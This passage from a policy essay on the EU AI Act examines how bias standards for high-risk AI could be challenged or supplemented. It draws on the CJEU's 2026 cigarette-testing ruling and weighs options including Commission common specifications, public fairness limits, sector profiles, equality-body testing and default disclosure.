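The most revealing later case is about cigarettes. An EU directive sets maximum levels for tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide and requires laboratories to measure them by ISO methods. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking argued that these methods were unrealistic, because smokers block part of the filter when they hold a cigarette. In 2018 it asked the Dutch product safety authority to ensure that cigarettes on sale met the limits. The authority refused, and the foundation went to court.

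A court in Rotterdam agreed with the foundation about the method. On appeal, the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in April 2026. The Court's press release, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), explains that the foundation must have free access to the ISO standards and that the EU must pay for that access. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and stressed that it did not affect copyright protection.

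The foundation still lost on the point it cared about. In the operative part of *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people who have had access to the official standards cannot use the lack of publication to insist on a different method. Because the foundation could read the test it thought was wrong, it could not use this argument to replace it.

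An authority could more easily depart from a bias standard. The tobacco directive itself prescribes the ISO methods, whereas following a harmonised standard under the AI Act only creates a presumption of conformity, which an authority can rebut with other evidence. If the standard measured false negatives, the authority could measure false positives and argue that a company that met the standard had still breached Article 10. The problem in the cigarette case could still arise if a future law made one fairness test compulsory.

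### Could a rejected borrower challenge the standard?

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan, and she believes that the bias standard let the model's developer ignore a disadvantage to part-time workers. She could try to have the EU courts annul the Commission's decision to cite the standard. She would have to sue within about two months of the decision's publication, possibly before she had applied for the loan. She would also have to show that the decision concerned her directly, which would be difficult because the decision affects how authorities treat the developer and does not itself refuse anyone credit. Governments and the European Parliament do not have to show direct concern, so they are better placed to sue.

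A slower route resembles the one the Dutch foundation took. The AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority. If the authority refused to act because the developer had followed a cited standard, the woman could challenge the refusal in a national court, where national law allows it. That court could then ask the Court of Justice whether the Commission's decision was valid.

She would still have to win the argument about fairness. EU judges usually overturn a complex technical assessment only if it contains a manifest error, which is hard to make about a word as loose as "appropriate". If she won, the developer would lose the presumption of conformity for its model, but the ruling would not get her a loan.

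A discrimination claim against the bank would nearly always serve her better. Challenging the standard makes more sense for an organisation that wants to change the rules for everybody and can wait. The Dutch foundation waited nearly eight years between its first request and the 2026 judgment.

### Can the Commission write its own rules?

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications if it meets two conditions, both of which are in the text the European Commission publishes. The first is that it has asked for a standard and one of these things has happened:

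- No European standards organisation accepted the request.
- The standards did not arrive by the deadline.
- The standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns".
- The standards do not comply with the request.

The other condition is that the Commission has not cited a standard covering the relevant requirements and does not expect to within a reasonable period.

For bias, the missed deadlines already satisfy the first condition. The second is more doubtful, because the Commission could say it expects a citation in 2027. The Act does not define a reasonable period, but one that ended after the rules began to apply would be hard to defend.

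The second condition also weakens the ground on fundamental rights. Suppose the Commission cites the bias standard as covering Article 10, and two years later researchers show that companies can use it to hide large disadvantages for ethnic minorities. The standard would clearly address fundamental rights insufficiently. But on a literal reading the Commission could not adopt common specifications, perhaps not even after withdrawing the citation, because the condition requires that no reference "has been published". A court might well read the article more generously, since otherwise the ground would be useless just when evidence of harm appeared. The Commission would be safer using the ground before it cites a weak standard.

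To adopt common specifications, the Commission must consult the Act's advisory forum, which includes industry, civil society and academics, with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights as a permanent member. National representatives then vote on the text. A government that later finds the specifications inadequate can ask the Commission to amend them. This process is less directly democratic than a parliamentary decision, but the national representatives act for governments that answer to voters.

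The Commission does not seem keen to use this power. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it said it was not planning common specifications "at this stage" and might publish guidance instead. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It values standards because they reflect the state of the art and a consensus among industry and societal groups.

There are decent reasons for this reluctance. A rival text from Brussels might discourage the unpaid experts who are trying to finish the standard, and the Commission would have to answer the same questions itself. But guidance gives no presumption of conformity, so a company that followed it would have less protection in a dispute. The reluctance also undermines the Commission's power to refuse a standard, because a committee has less reason to fear rejection when it knows that officials have no specifications ready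 to replace its text.

### Public limits for private tests

Standards bodies could instead define only the measurements and leave a public body to set the limits. CEN and CENELEC would specify how to calculate a false positive rate, how large the sample must be and what the company must record. The Commission, legislators or a financial supervisor would decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable in lending.

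The EU already does this for some medical tests. Under the Commission's common specifications, a laboratory test that screens blood donations for HIV must give a negative result for at least 99.5% of uninfected donors. But doctors can establish who is infected, and nobody benefits from a wrong result, whereas a limit on differences between groups involves a trade-off.

In the earlier credit example, the model wrongly refuses 20% of reliable borrowers in group A and 5% in group B. Suppose a public body limited the gap to ten points. If the company could not improve its model and kept precision at 80%, it would have to lower group A's rate to 15%. It would then wrongly refuse 75 reliable borrowers in the group instead of 100, but it would refuse only 300 of the group's 500 future defaulters instead of 400. Someone has to decide whether 25 fewer wrongful refusals are worth 100 more bad loans.

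A public limit addresses the complaint that a private committee lacks the authority to make that decision, and it stops each company from choosing its own limit. Setting one would require a slow and probably bitter political argument, which the legislators avoided when they wrote "appropriate measures". A fixed number could also be wrong for some markets from the start, though it would do less damage if it only triggered an investigation.

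Article 41 is an awkward legal basis for this arrangement because the Commission must repeal common specifications when it later cites a standard that covers the same requirements. If Annex ZA of the measurement standard listed all of Article 10 as covered, a public limit on bias could not exist alongside the standard. To avoid this, the annex would have to leave the acceptable level of bias uncovered, or legislators would have to amend the Act.

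### Separate rules for each use

Bisconti and Galisai propose a different division, between general standards and sector profiles. A profile for one use would add its own metrics, operating conditions and limits. In their example, the profile for a tool that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first could set a minimum rate for detecting illness and require the tool's confidence estimates to be reliable for specified demographic groups.

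Lending and hiring could then each have suitable metrics, and the drafters would no longer need wording vague enough to cover both.

It would also mean a lot more drafting, and many of the same overworked experts would have to do it. The Act lists eight sensitive areas, and some contain several different uses. If the Commission requested a lending profile in January 2027 and CEN took its usual 28.5 months, the profile would be ready in about June 2029, a year and a half after the rules start to apply.

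Enforcement would become more complicated too. Bisconti and Galisai warn that an AI authority and a sector regulator may each assume the other is responsible for a particular check. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) raises a similar doubt about how general technical measures will fit the responsibilities of authorities in each sector. It adds that methods for managing risks to fundamental rights are less mature than those for health and safety. More specific rules are worth having only if someone knows enough to write them, and that may happen sooner for credit scoring than for migration or policing.

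Sector profiles also leave open who should set the limits. If CEN and CENELEC wrote the profiles, the same national bodies would vote on those limits, and consumer groups and unions would still have no vote. The proposal makes most sense if experts choose the tests for each use and a public body sets the numerical limits.

### Testing by equality bodies

Equality bodies could test systems themselves instead of having to ask a market surveillance authority to organise a test. They would need a budget, direct access to high-risk systems and the right to choose what to test.

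Involving an equality body would address the weakness of internal control, under which the company that sells a credit model also picks the metrics and judges the results. An equality body has no product to sell and would know which differences matter in discrimination law. It could also examine whatever a standard had left out, including combinations such as age and sex.

The work would be expensive. Suppose an equality body wants to know whether a model wrongly refuses 15% of reliable borrowers in one group and 10% in another. It would need about 680 reliable borrowers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. If it was comparing ethnic groups, it would also need to know each borrower's ethnicity. A small national body could do this for a few widely used products, but not for every hiring tool on sale.

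Submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex would be cheaper, but it would miss most indirect discrimination. The body would also need to keep testing separate from its other work, because a company may be less willing to share data with an organisation that could later support a case against the company's customers.

### Disclosure by default

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose ethical disclosure by default, in which a standard would require companies to report their fairness choices and leave the judgement to people closer to the system's use. The credit company, for example, could publish the correct and incorrect decisions for each group, the metrics it considered, the gap it was willing to accept and its reasons. A bank could then choose another product, and an equality body would know where to start investigating.

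The proposal mainly addresses metric shopping. A company could still prefer the metric that made its model look best, but it would have to disclose the others too. The proposal also fits the existing law better than the alternatives. Article 13 already requires instructions to describe performance for particular groups "when appropriate", and the bias standard could explain when that is. This would not require the Commission to set a limit or legislators to amend the Act.

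Public reporting puts the burden on the people who have to read and use the reports. A large bank can hire statisticians to compare two models, while a small employer may buy the cheaper one. Companies will also say that some of the information is commercially sensitive, and they will sometimes be right. New York's experience with hiring audits suggests that some will publish very little unless inspectors check. And if every bank in town uses the same software, borrowers it disadvantages have nowhere else to apply, whatever the public report shows.
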